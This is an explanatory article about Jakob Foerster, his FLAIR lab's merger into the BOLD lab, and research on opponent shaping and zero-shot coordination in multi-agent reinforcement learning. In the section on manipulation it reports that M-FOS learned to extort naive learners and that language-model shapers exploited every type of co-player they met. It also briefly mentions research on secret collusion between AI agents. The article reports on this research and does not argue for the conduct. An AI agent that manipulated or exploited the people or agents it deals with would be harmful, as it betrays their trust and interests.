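# Jakob Foerster's influence through the FLAIR lab and opponent-shaping research

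## Who is Jakob Foerster, and what was the FLAIR lab?

Jakob Foerster is an associate professor of engineering science at the University of Oxford. He works on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn from rewards by trial and error in a shared environment. From 2021 to 2026 he led the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR). In June 2026 FLAIR merged with four other university groups into the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which he now directs.

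Foerster had already worked on opponent shaping and zero-shot coordination when he came to Oxford as a professor. Opponent shaping means choosing behaviour or learning updates for their effect on how other agents learn. He and his co-authors brought it into deep learning while he was an Oxford doctoral student working at OpenAI. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents separately so that they cooperate well when they first meet, and he developed it at Facebook AI Research in California. FLAIR built on both ideas but did not originate them.

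### Why naive learners end up defecting

A general-sum game is one in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, so that all can gain or lose together. Two self-driving cars at a junction are in such a game, because each gains by going first but both lose if they crash. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) pointed out that most work in deep multi-agent learning had instead studied either fully cooperative games or zero-sum ones, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because progress is easier to measure in them.

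The standard test case is the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). In every round two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A common set of payoffs counts years in prison as negative numbers. Your payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **You defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

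You score one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if you both defect, you each get −2, when you would each have got −1 by cooperating. Selfish players can't avoid this in a single round, but they can in a repeated game, because they can respond to each other's moves. The best-known way to do so is tit-for-tat, a strategy popularized by Robert Axelrod's work, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

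Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how strongly the other player reciprocates. If you cooperate with probability *p* and the other player with probability *q*, your expected payoff in a round is 2*q* − *p* − 2, so cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Now suppose the other player cooperates with probability *a* after you cooperate and *b* after you defect, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight you put on the next round relative to this one. Cooperating loses you 1 now and gains you 2γ(*a* − *b*) a round later, so it is worthwhile only if γ(*a* − *b*) is more than one half. Against tit-for-tat, *a* − *b* equals 1, so you should cooperate if γ is more than one half.

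A naive learner is an agent that improves its own reward by gradient steps and treats the other agents as fixed. For player 1 the rule is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two players' policies. In the IPD, they are roughly how likely each player is to cooperate after each possible outcome of the last round. V₁ is player 1's expected total reward, with later rounds discounted, and δ is the step size.

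When two of these learners start with random policies, neither reliably rewards cooperation. *a* − *b* is as likely to be negative as positive, and it is seldom large, so the gradient usually points both players towards defecting. Once one player defects regardless of what the other does, *a* − *b* is zero, the other's best reply is to defect, and the pair is stuck. In principle, a player could break out by starting to reciprocate. But each cooperative reply lowers its own payoff by 1, and much of the benefit comes only after the other player has *learned* that cooperation gets rewarded. The naive rule leaves out that part of the benefit because it holds θ₂ constant.

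Foerster and Chen's team tested this with exact gradients, so sampling noise can't explain the result. Over 50 training runs, the naive pairs settled into mutual defection, with an average reward of about −2 a round. They noted that this agreed with earlier work by Sandholm and Crites on independent learners in the same game. Their new contribution was LOLA (the initials of the paper's title), a remedy that differentiates through the opponent's next learning step and so restores the missing return to the calculation.

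### Foerster before the lab

Foerster came to machine learning from neuroscience. The two oldest papers on his publication list are a 2011 study of how the brain controls birdsong and a 2015 *Nature* paper on how bats' brains encode head direction. He traces his machine learning career to a cold email he sent to Nando de Freitas, which is now posted on his website. De Freitas then co-wrote Foerster's 2016 papers on agents that learn to communicate.

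He did his doctorate in WhiRL, Shimon Whiteson's reinforcement-learning lab at Oxford, which still lists him among its doctoral students. During his doctorate he interned at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, according to the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster* page. He worked on LOLA while at OpenAI. Foerster shares first authorship of the paper with Richard Chen of OpenAI, and Whiteson is a co-author, so this research was a collaboration between a university group and a company from the start.

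After his doctorate he became a research scientist at Facebook AI Research, and in 2019 he received a CIFAR AI chair, a Canadian research award. A second profile, *Jakob Foerster*, from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, dates the development of zero-shot coordination to his time at Facebook. This is consistent with the dates of his papers. His first paper with the term in its title came out in 2020, with Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, and three more followed at conferences in 2021.

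### FLAIR, 2021 to 2026

Foerster joined Oxford's engineering department in the autumn of 2021. Chris Lu, who became one of the lab's most prolific students, began his doctorate there that October. Foerster later split his time "50/50 between FAIR (MetaAI) and Oxford (FLAIR)", according to his website. He had worked at FAIR before Oxford, when Meta was still called Facebook.

Foerster warned applicants that funding was a recurring problem at Oxford, particularly for overseas students, and urged them to apply for outside scholarships, such as the Cooperative AI Foundation's. Students also helped to raise money for the lab. Lu co-wrote its successful applications to Oracle and GoodAI in 2022 and to an academic programme for Gemma, Google's family of open models, in 2024. Foerster won a starting grant from the European Research Council in 2023.

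Foerster told would-be visitors that FLAIR collaborated "extremely broadly", and the author lists of its papers support this. JaxMARL, a software library for multi-agent experiments that the lab announced in November 2023, has 21 authors, including Whiteson and Tim Rocktäschel of University College London (UCL), both of whom later helped to set up BOLD. This makes it hard to separate FLAIR from neighbouring groups, and Foerster's name on a paper is weak evidence that the other authors belonged to his lab.

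Opponent shaping was also a smaller part of the lab's work than Foerster's reputation might suggest. Of the thirty papers on Lu's website, five are about opponent shaping, published from 2022 to 2024. More of them are about programs that discover new learning algorithms. Foerster's own list of research interests begins with what to do when human data run out and computers keep getting faster. Opponent shaping appears there once, in brackets, for applications in biology, while human-AI coordination has its own entry, with zero-shot coordination as the example. FLAIR looks more like a general reinforcement-learning lab with strong work on opponent shaping than a lab built around it.

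### The merger into BOLD

On 23 June 2026 the British government announced two new AI research labs: BOLD, led by Foerster, and a UCL lab on new AI architectures and open-source models, led by David Barber. According to the government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*, the two labs will share up to £60 million over six years. The original plan was for one lab and £40 million.

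BOLD's half is usually given as £30 million, the figure Ntumba used for Imperial College London in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, but that is the maximum. UKRI, the public body that funds research in Britain, initially committed about £8 million to each lab and made the rest depend on an assessment in autumn 2026. In an advertisement for twelve-month research fellowships, the University of Oxford gave the same split for BOLD, with around £8 million at first and potentially £22 million more. It also promised three million hours of graphics-processor time on Isambard, a national computing facility, over the first year and a half.

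The new lab combined five groups, FLAIR, WhiRL, DARK, AIRL and LASP, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*. DARK is the UCL group in which Rocktäschel supervised doctoral students, and AIRL is Antoine Cully's robotics group at Imperial. Several of the people involved had known each other for years. Foerster had been a doctoral student in WhiRL and Rocktäschel a postdoc there, so the merger put Foerster at the head of a lab that included the group where he had trained.

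According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*, the academic leads would combine their individual labs and run BOLD as one entity, ending FLAIR as a separate group. The new lab is much larger than any of the labs it combined, with more than 80 researchers across the three universities and plans to recruit 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students in its first phase.

BOLD's programme has three pillars:

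- **Beyond backpropagation** looks for ways to train AI that need less computing power, memory and energy than the standard method, which works backwards through a neural network to find how each connection should change.
- **Human-centric learning and discovery** trains AI systems to work with people, including as "co-scientists" that help research teams to generate ideas and test hypotheses.
- **Embodied learning** is about robots and other physical systems that must adapt with little data and only the computing power they carry.

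Opponent shaping is not one of BOLD's pillars. BOLD researchers could still work on it, and pillars written for public funders tend to be broad enough to cover most topics. But the programme matches the priorities on Foerster's website, which puts learning without more human data first and mentions opponent shaping only as an aside. Zero-shot coordination is closer to the programme, since the second pillar shares its aim of AI that works well with people. That pillar is also broad enough to include automated research, in which AI systems propose, run and write up studies. Some of the lab's members had already started working on this.

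### Students and collaborators

Of the six people around Foerster who matter most to the history of opponent shaping, two were his doctoral students. Accounts of the research tend to describe everyone around him as "his group".

| Person | Formal tie to Foerster | Main joint work | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Lu | Doctoral student at FLAIR from 2021 | *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022); *The AI Scientist* (2024) | Researcher at OpenAI, since October 2024 |
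| Timon Willi | Doctoral student at FLAIR | *COLA* (2022); *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2024) | Doctoral student at FLAIR, as of late 2024 |
| Alistair Letcher | Co-author | *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018); *COLA* (2022) | None confirmed; recent papers on quantum computing |
| Christian Schroeder de Witt | Fellow doctoral student in WhiRL; co-author | *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2019); *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) | Head of the Oxford Witt Lab |
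| Akbir Khan | Co-author; doctoral student at UCL | *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2024) | Member of technical staff at Anthropic |
| Johannes Treutlein | Co-author; doctoral studies at Berkeley | *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021); *COLA* (2022) | Alignment researcher at Anthropic, since 2024 |

Letcher co-authored papers with Foerster, but the evidence doesn't show that he was a member of FLAIR. His 2018 master's thesis, *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, covers the same subject as *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018). Both men gave Oxford as their affiliation on that paper, but it appeared three years before Foerster's lab began. In *publications*, Letcher lists seven papers with Foerster between 2019 and 2025, four of them from the FLAIR years. Their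 collaboration produced some of the theory that later work on opponent shaping depends on.

Schroeder de Witt was a fellow doctoral student of Foerster's under Whiteson. He now has his own group in the same Oxford department, where he works on what he calls multi-agent security, the study of threats such as secret collusion between AI agents. The University of Oxford's *Christian Schroeder de Witt* page credits him with defining that field.

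The UCL DARK Lab lists Khan as a doctoral student from 2021 to 2025. Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette supervised him. He also made grants for the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the *Akbir Khan* page of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Treutlein studied at Oxford and in Toronto and Berlin before starting a doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Johannes Treutlein* page. His 2021 paper with Foerster on zero-shot coordination came out a few months before FLAIR opened. He has since moved to alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein* page.

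## How did Foerster's students and co-authors develop opponent shaping?

Foerster's students and co-authors mostly developed opponent shaping by fixing faults in existing methods. LOLA, the first of these methods, got self-interested learners to cooperate. But it could drive both players away from good outcomes, it modelled other LOLA learners inaccurately, it used only a one-step lookahead, and its results depended on an arbitrary choice of how to parameterize the policy.

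### LOLA

A naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its reward given both players' current parameters. A LOLA agent tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after the opponent's next learning step. For Δθ₂ it uses the step a naive opponent would take, η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the opponent's step size. The opponent's reward V₂ depends partly on θ₁, so player 1 can change the opponent's step by changing its own policy. Foerster and colleagues approximated the new objective, for small steps, as V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂. This gave them the rule

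θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

LOLA adds the last term to the naive rule. The term's first factor is how much player 1 gains when player 2's policy shifts, and its second is how a change in player 1's policy changes what player 2 learns. In the IPD, player 1 gains when player 2 cooperates more, and player 2 learns to cooperate more when player 1 rewards cooperation, so the term pushes player 1 towards reciprocating.

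With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81% and averaged −1.06 a round, compared with about −2 for naive pairs. When the LOLA agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, the probability was 66% and the average was −1.17.

The team also used Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich's coin game, a harder version of the same dilemma. A red and a blue agent move around a small grid and score a point for every coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points. Naive learners took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. That fell to about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's parameters from its moves, not far above the 50% expected from indiscriminate collecting.

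Foerster and Chen's team tested whether an agent could exploit LOLA by modelling its opponent as a LOLA learner. This agent scored −1.17 against LOLA, worse than the −1.04 an ordinary LOLA agent scored. They warned that a search method not limited to small gradient steps might do better, and one later did.

### The Tandem game and Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues built a simple game in which LOLA leaves both players worse off. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push the pedals with forces *x* and *y*. The bicycle moves smoothly only if *x* is about −*y*, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Each wants to minimize a loss:

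L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Each rider's own gradient is 2(*s* − 1), where *s* = *x* + *y*, so naive learning stops wherever *s* = 1. These fixed points are all stable, meaning that learning returns to the line *s* = 1 after a small disturbance. Riders who start with *x* = *y* end at *x* = *y* = ½, where each loss is 0.

Now let both riders use LOLA, and call the step size they expect of each other the look-ahead, α. Rider 1 expects rider 2 to change *y* by −2α(*s* − 1), and each unit of *y* changes rider 1's loss by 2*s*. To first order, rider 1 is therefore minimizing L₁ − 4α*s*(*s* − 1), and the gradient with respect to *x* is

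2(s − 1) − 4α(s − 1) − 4αs

The middle part allows for where rider 2 is about to move. Foerster and Chen's original rule left it out, but Letcher's team kept it. The last part does the shaping. At *s* = 1 the first two parts vanish and the shaping part is still −4α, so rider 1 pedals harder in the expectation that rider 2 will ease off. Rider 2 does the same, and they come to rest only where the whole gradient is zero:

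s = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α)

With α = 0.1, *s* is 4/3. Riders who apply equal force end at *x* = *y* = 2/3, and each has a loss of 16/9 − 4/3 = 4/9 instead of 0. Letcher's team got the same average loss over 300 training runs. A smaller look-ahead α reduces the loss but slows learning, because α also sets the learning rate. If α is one quarter or more, the riders never settle and their combined force diverges.

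Letcher's team called this behaviour "arrogant". Removing the shaping part stops it and leaves LookAhead, a method Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser published in 2010. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the IPD. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) instead multiplies the shaping part by a number *p* between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step using two rules. The first keeps *p* small enough that the update never points against LookAhead's. The second shrinks *p* towards zero as the players' own gradients become small, because a fixed point may then be close. SOS uses the smaller of the two values.

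SOS matched LOLA in the IPD and brought the average Tandem loss back to 0. Letcher's team also proved that, with small enough steps, SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to one. The proof requires the game's matrix of second derivatives to be invertible. Tandem's matrix isn't invertible, because its stable points form a line, so the theorem doesn't cover the example that motivated it. Stable fixed points can also be poor outcomes, so in the IPD the researchers let shaping fade only at the last moment to keep SOS from settling at a poor one.

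### COLA and the limits of consistency

Each LOLA rider wrongly expects the other to give way. Letcher had suggested in his thesis that this error caused the trouble, since LOLA treats its opponent as naive even when the opponent is another LOLA agent. You could give each agent a model of a LOLA opponent, but that opponent would then need a model of the new agent, and so on. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) showed in *COLA* that this regress doesn't always converge. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead of 1, the predicted steps roughly double with every level.

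They defined the goal directly instead. Let f₁ and f₂ be the changes that the two players make to their parameters. The pair is consistent if, for all θ₁ and θ₂,

f₁ = −α · ∂L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)/∂θ₁

f₂ = −α · ∂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

Each player then responds to the step the other will actually take. COLA trains two neural networks to represent f₁ and f₂ by reducing the difference between the two sides of these equations.

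Consistency didn't remove the arrogance, as the Tandem game with α = 1 shows. Suppose each rider always changes their force by 1 − *s*/2. If rider 1 expects this from rider 2, rider 1's loss is (1 + *s*/2)² − 2*x*. Its gradient is *s*/2 − 1, so rider 1 changes force by 1 − *s*/2, as rider 2 expects. The rules are therefore consistent, but at *s* = 1 both riders still push harder by ½. They stop at *s* = 2, where riders who push equally each have a loss of 2. Willi and Letcher's team proved more generally that, whatever the look-ahead, no linear consistent rule in this game preserves more than one of the stable points.

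This refuted Letcher's earlier hypothesis. The consistency equations still contain a timing error that he and his co-authors had described in the SOS paper. In the equations, the opponent's step responds to a change that the opponent can't see until its next update.

In practice, COLA converged at larger look-aheads than LOLA. In the IPD with a look-ahead of 1, it found a noisy strategy similar to tit-for-tat, with a nearly optimal total score. With a look-ahead of 0.03, every method in the comparison defected.

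### M-FOS and extortion

LOLA, SOS and COLA all need the derivatives of the opponent's learning step, and all of them shape only the immediate future. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed both restrictions. Their method, M-FOS, treats shaping as a meta-game, whose single moves are whole episodes of the original game. In the IPD it works like this:

1. Both players start with random policies.
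2. The M-FOS agent looks at both current policies and chooses its own policy for the next episode.
3. The two play the episode. The M-FOS agent's total reward in it is its reward for one move of the meta-game.
4. The opponent learns from the episode in its own way.
5. After 100 episodes, training adjusts how the M-FOS agent chooses policies, so as to raise its total over all of them. A new opponent then starts from scratch.

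The opponent's learning is now part of how the meta-game changes after a move. The agent can discover those changes by ordinary trial and error, so it doesn't need the opponent's gradients, reward function or learning rule. It can also accept a loss in early episodes to gain more later. In the small games the agent still read the opponent's policy directly, but in the coin game it saw only past play.

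Lu and Willi's team ran a round-robin in the IPD. Each row gives one method's average score against the method in the column:

| | Against M-FOS | Against naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | −1.01 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
| **Naive learner** | −2.14 | −1.98 | −1.52 |
| **LOLA** | −2.09 | −1.30 | −1.09 |

Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, so a player can score above −1 only if the opponent scores below it. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between an extortionate policy and defection. The naive learner updated in steps too small to keep up with the switches. It scored −2.14, though always defecting would have guaranteed it at least −2.

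In extortion, a player uses a strategy to which the opponent's best response gives the extorter the larger share of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can do this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) by tying the two scores together so that whatever the opponent gains, the extorter gains more. M-FOS came close to this strategy against an opponent that always played the best response to its next policy, and scored −0.71. Lu and Willi's team believed M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover extortion.

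### Is shaping just manipulation?

An agent that can train others to accept a bad deal looks like a manipulator, and researchers in the field acknowledge this. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) defined shaping as acting "to manipulate" a co-player's learning. The risk also extends beyond small neural networks. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), shapers built on language models exploited every type of co-player they met in three games.

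If every agent uses opponent shaping, perhaps none gets exploited, because two shapers who meet end up cooperating. In the round-robin, paired LOLA agents scored −1.09 each and paired M-FOS agents scored −1.01 each.

But the M-FOS result depended on how the agents were trained. Two M-FOS agents training together are in effect naive learners in the meta-game, so their training has the usual instability. Lu and Willi's team therefore trained both sides on the same schedule, starting with only naive learners as opponents and gradually replacing them with M-FOS agents.

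Pairing different kinds of shapers is a harder test. LOLA is also a shaper, but it scored only −2.09 against M-FOS when M-FOS was trained with a genetic algorithm. When M-FOS was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, the two cooperated, scoring about −1.03 and −1.02. So whether these two shapers cooperated depended on how M-FOS was trained. The main results use whichever training method did better for M-FOS.

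Shaping can fail even when both agents use the same method. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 100. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each drove straight to try to make the other swerve, the same arrogance as in the Tandem game but with higher stakes.

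Khan and Willi's team ran the most direct test, in a larger grid version of the IPD. They used self-play, which pairs an agent with its training partner or a copy of itself, and cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Two copies of their own method, Shaper, scored 16.48 each, and two M-FOS agents scored 16.25 each. When Shaper played M-FOS, they scored only 7.32 and 5.08, about the same as two naive learners (5.56 each). Mixed pairs can also do well. Shaper and the Good Shepherd, a simpler method that Jan Balaguer and colleagues published around the same time as M-FOS, scored 28.61 and 20.23, each more than it scored with its own copy.

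The reply therefore holds for shapers trained with the same recipe but is unreliable for shapers trained differently. It also doesn't address naive learners, which shapers can still exploit.

### Does opponent shaping scale?

The IPD policies in most of these experiments consist of five probabilities. In a neural network, many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, and LOLA's update can depend on which set the network has. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) applied one LOLA update to each of two networks that behaved identically but had different weights, and the resulting policies were very different. In another test, they kept the game and the available policies the same and changed only the coordinates used to describe the policies, and LOLA stopped finding tit-for-tat altogether.

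Their remedy, POLA, measures the size of a step by how much it changes behaviour. Each player minimizes its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from its previous policy, and assumes the opponent does the same. The researchers proved that players who start with the same behaviour end with the same behaviour, however they represent it, provided each minimization has a single solution. With recurrent networks that remembered the whole game, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against a constant defector, while LOLA agents often learned to defect.

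Exact POLA updates are usually too hard to compute, and the approximations need many simulated games for each step. POLA also isn't consistent in the sense COLA defines, and COLA's updates still depend on how the policy is parameterized.

Khan and colleagues took the meta-game route to larger environments. M-FOS uses one network to adapt between episodes and another to act within them. Shaper does both with a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. In the grid version of the IPD, agents with a limited view collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold sets how likely they are to cooperate when they interact. These are the scores against naive learners:

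| Method | Its own score | Naive learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| M-FOS | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Here shaping made both players far better off, and M-FOS left its opponent ahead. But Shaper did this by restricting its opponent's options. Early on, it picked up nearly all the coins, especially the "defect" ones, so the other agent had little but "cooperate" coins left to learn with. In simpler games Shaper exploited its opponent, scoring −0.1 to the opponent's −2.8 in a long but finite IPD.

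The same experiments weakened some of the earlier evidence on scaling. A skilled agent in the coin game can take every coin before a beginner reaches it, so the beginner learns nothing, which can look like successful shaping. An agent can also often tell who has just defected from the position of the agents and coins, so it can punish defection without remembering anything. Khan and Willi's team concluded that the coin game was a poor test of long-term strategy, although the LOLA, M-FOS and POLA papers had all used it as their harder test.

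In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) asked how much experience an M-FOS agent needs. They replaced its continuous range of policies with a finite grid and proved a bound on this amount that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the original game and with the number of agents. The growth arises because each pair of policies is a separate state of the meta-game. Dividing each of the five IPD probabilities into ten levels gives 100,000 possible policies per player and ten billion pairs. Experiments in Matching Pennies, a small zero-sum game, showed the same exponential growth.

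This bound shows how much experience is enough for one method that stores its values in a table. Other methods may need less, and Shaper's neural network worked in a game far too large for a table. The bound also covers only the shaping of naive learners, not how hard it is for two shapers to learn to cooperate. Almost all of these experiments had just two players, but a later method, Advantage Alignment, can handle more, according to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026).

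## How did opponent shaping and zero-shot coordination spread into cooperative AI?

Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems better at finding and keeping to mutually beneficial outcomes with people and with each other. Foerster co-wrote the main papers on zero-shot coordination, first at Facebook and then at FLAIR. Opponent shaping has spread further beyond his own research, and groups in Montreal, London and Indiana that he doesn't lead have built their own methods on it. All of this work is still in games and simulations.

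### The lever game and Other-Play

Suppose you and a stranger face the same ten levers, and each of you must pull one without talking. If you pull the same lever, you both get its payoff. Otherwise you get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. You have no shared convention for choosing among the nine, so if you both guess, you match one time in nine and can expect about 0.11. If you both pull the tenth lever, you each get 0.9.

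Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used this game to show how self-play can fail. Two agents that train together can settle on the third lever, for example, and get 1, so self-play never leads them to the 0.9 lever. But agents from separate training runs usually settle on different levers and get nothing when paired.

Other-Play uses the fact that the nine levers are interchangeable: you can relabel them without changing the game. Let φ be a relabelling of this kind, and let J be the team's expected score. Self-play looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximize J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximizes the average over all relabellings of the partner's policy:

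E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

If both agents learn to pull the third lever, relabelling makes the partner's "third" lever equally likely to be any of the nine interchangeable levers, so they score 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever always keeps its label because no other lever pays the same, so agents that pull it still score 0.9. In practice, each agent trains on its own randomly relabelled copy of the game. The algorithm's main limitation is that someone has to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

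The team then tried Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and share a limited supply of hints about colours or numbers. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them.

SAD, the best learning method for Hanabi at the time, averaged 23.97 in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Without Other-Play, training SAD agents to predict which cards were playable raised it to 17.65. Combining the two additions raised it to 22.07, so Other-Play accounts for only part of the improvement.

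Twenty members of a board-game club also played one game with each of two bots, averaging 15.75 with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a high cross-play score does not guarantee that an agent will work well with people. An earlier bot with hand-written rules had also averaged about 15 with human partners.

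### Off-belief learning

Shuffling the colours doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and that code works just as well after a shuffle.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) dealt with such codes by changing what agents infer from each other's moves. Training starts from a reference policy π₀, usually one that moves at random. The agent then learns a policy π₁ that is optimal if everyone has played π₀ up to now and will play π₁ from now on. If a random player tells you that a card is green, you learn that it's green, but you can't infer anything from the choice of hint. The agent therefore relies only on literal information, but it can still plan to give useful information because it expects its partner to act sensibly on what it learns.

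The team illustrated this with a small game. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or quit with 1 point. Self-play agents use the light as a code, but "on" comes to mean cat in some runs and dog in others, so agents from different runs score +10 about half the time and −10 the other half. With off-belief learning, the light carries no information, so Alice shows Bob the pet and every pair scores +5.

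You can repeat the process with π₁ as the new reference policy. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner has been playing like a level-1 agent, so it can infer that the partner had a sensible reason for a hint. Hu and colleagues proved that a given reference policy always leads to the same new policy, which means that separate training runs should agree. These are their average scores in two-player Hanabi:

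| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents had a different network design, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the rest.

The uniqueness proof covers only games in which players take turns. When players make a single simultaneous choice, as in the lever game, off-belief learning is identical to self-play, so it doesn't make Other-Play redundant. Designers can impose an order on simultaneous moves, but the order may change what the agents learn.

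Both methods predate FLAIR, and all their authors were then at Facebook AI Research.

### FLAIR's test with human-like partners

Zero-shot coordination assumes that an agent's partner was trained with the same method, which isn't true of people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Hanabi benchmark for the harder case of coordinating with people. Most of the team, including Foerster, were at FLAIR.

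The challenge's organizers trained artificial stand-ins for human players on more than 147,000 games from a Hanabi website. The stand-ins first learned to imitate the players, then improved through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from the imitation. The second stage mattered because pure imitators played poorly in unfamiliar positions. Three-player teams of pure imitators scored zero in about 71% of games, compared with 0.27% for the finished stand-ins. Entrants can train on 3,079 of the human games, and they get one evaluation of 1,000 games against stand-ins that the organizers keep private.

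In the two-player game, off-belief learning came first with an average score of 21.04, close to the stand-ins' own 22.76. An agent trained as the best partner for an imitator scored 19.41, and Other-Play scored 13.91. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, scored 9.91 over 100 games when its prompt explained the human players' conventions and 5.43 when it didn't. It had the highest score in the three-player comparison, 14.62, but off-belief learning wasn't included. Much stronger language models have come out since.

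The best two-player agent on FLAIR's benchmark was one that Foerster's Facebook team had developed four years earlier, without any human data. This result supports the original idea, but also suggests that later methods had made little progress on this problem. Dizdarević and colleagues hadn't yet tested their stand-ins for human players with real people, and all the training games came from one community with its own conventions. The ranking could be different with casual players.

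### Opponent shaping at Mila

Aaron Courville's group at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, has produced two of the main opponent-shaping methods since M-FOS. Both aim to reduce the computation shaping requires by avoiding LOLA's derivatives and M-FOS's meta-game.

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler model of the opponent to predict how a change in your policy would change its behaviour, without simulating its learning. It assumes that the opponent chooses action b in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(Q₂(s, b)), where Q₂(s, b) is the total reward the opponent can expect after taking that action. The opponent therefore favours actions with higher expected reward, and that reward depends partly on how you respond. If you start to defect after the opponent defects, defection becomes worth less to it, and the model predicts that it will defect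 less.

LOQA agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the IPD. In the coin game, they scored 0.3 each when paired together, close to the 0.35 that two unconditional cooperators score, and lost only 0.05 against a constant defector. Training took two hours on one GPU, compared with eight hours for POLA. LOQA builds on Foerster's work on LOLA and also uses DiCE, a gradient estimator that he and others published in 2018.

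Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified shaping further. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary methods make actions with positive advantages more likely. Advantage Alignment keeps this procedure but replaces player 1's advantage at time t with

A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) · A²ₜ

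A¹ and A² are the two players' advantages, and the sum runs over all earlier times k. γ is the discount factor, and β is how strongly the opponent favours actions that give it more reward. The sum measures how well things have gone for you so far. The extra term rewards you for helping the opponent when the sum is positive and for hurting the opponent when it's negative.

For example, suppose βγ is 1 and cooperating has an advantage of −1 for you and +2 for the opponent. If your past advantages sum to +1, the new advantage is −1 + 2 = 1, so you learn to cooperate more. If they sum to −1, the new advantage is −1 − 2 = −3, so you learn to cooperate less. This is the logic of tit-for-tat, and the trained agents learned a similar strategy in the IPD.

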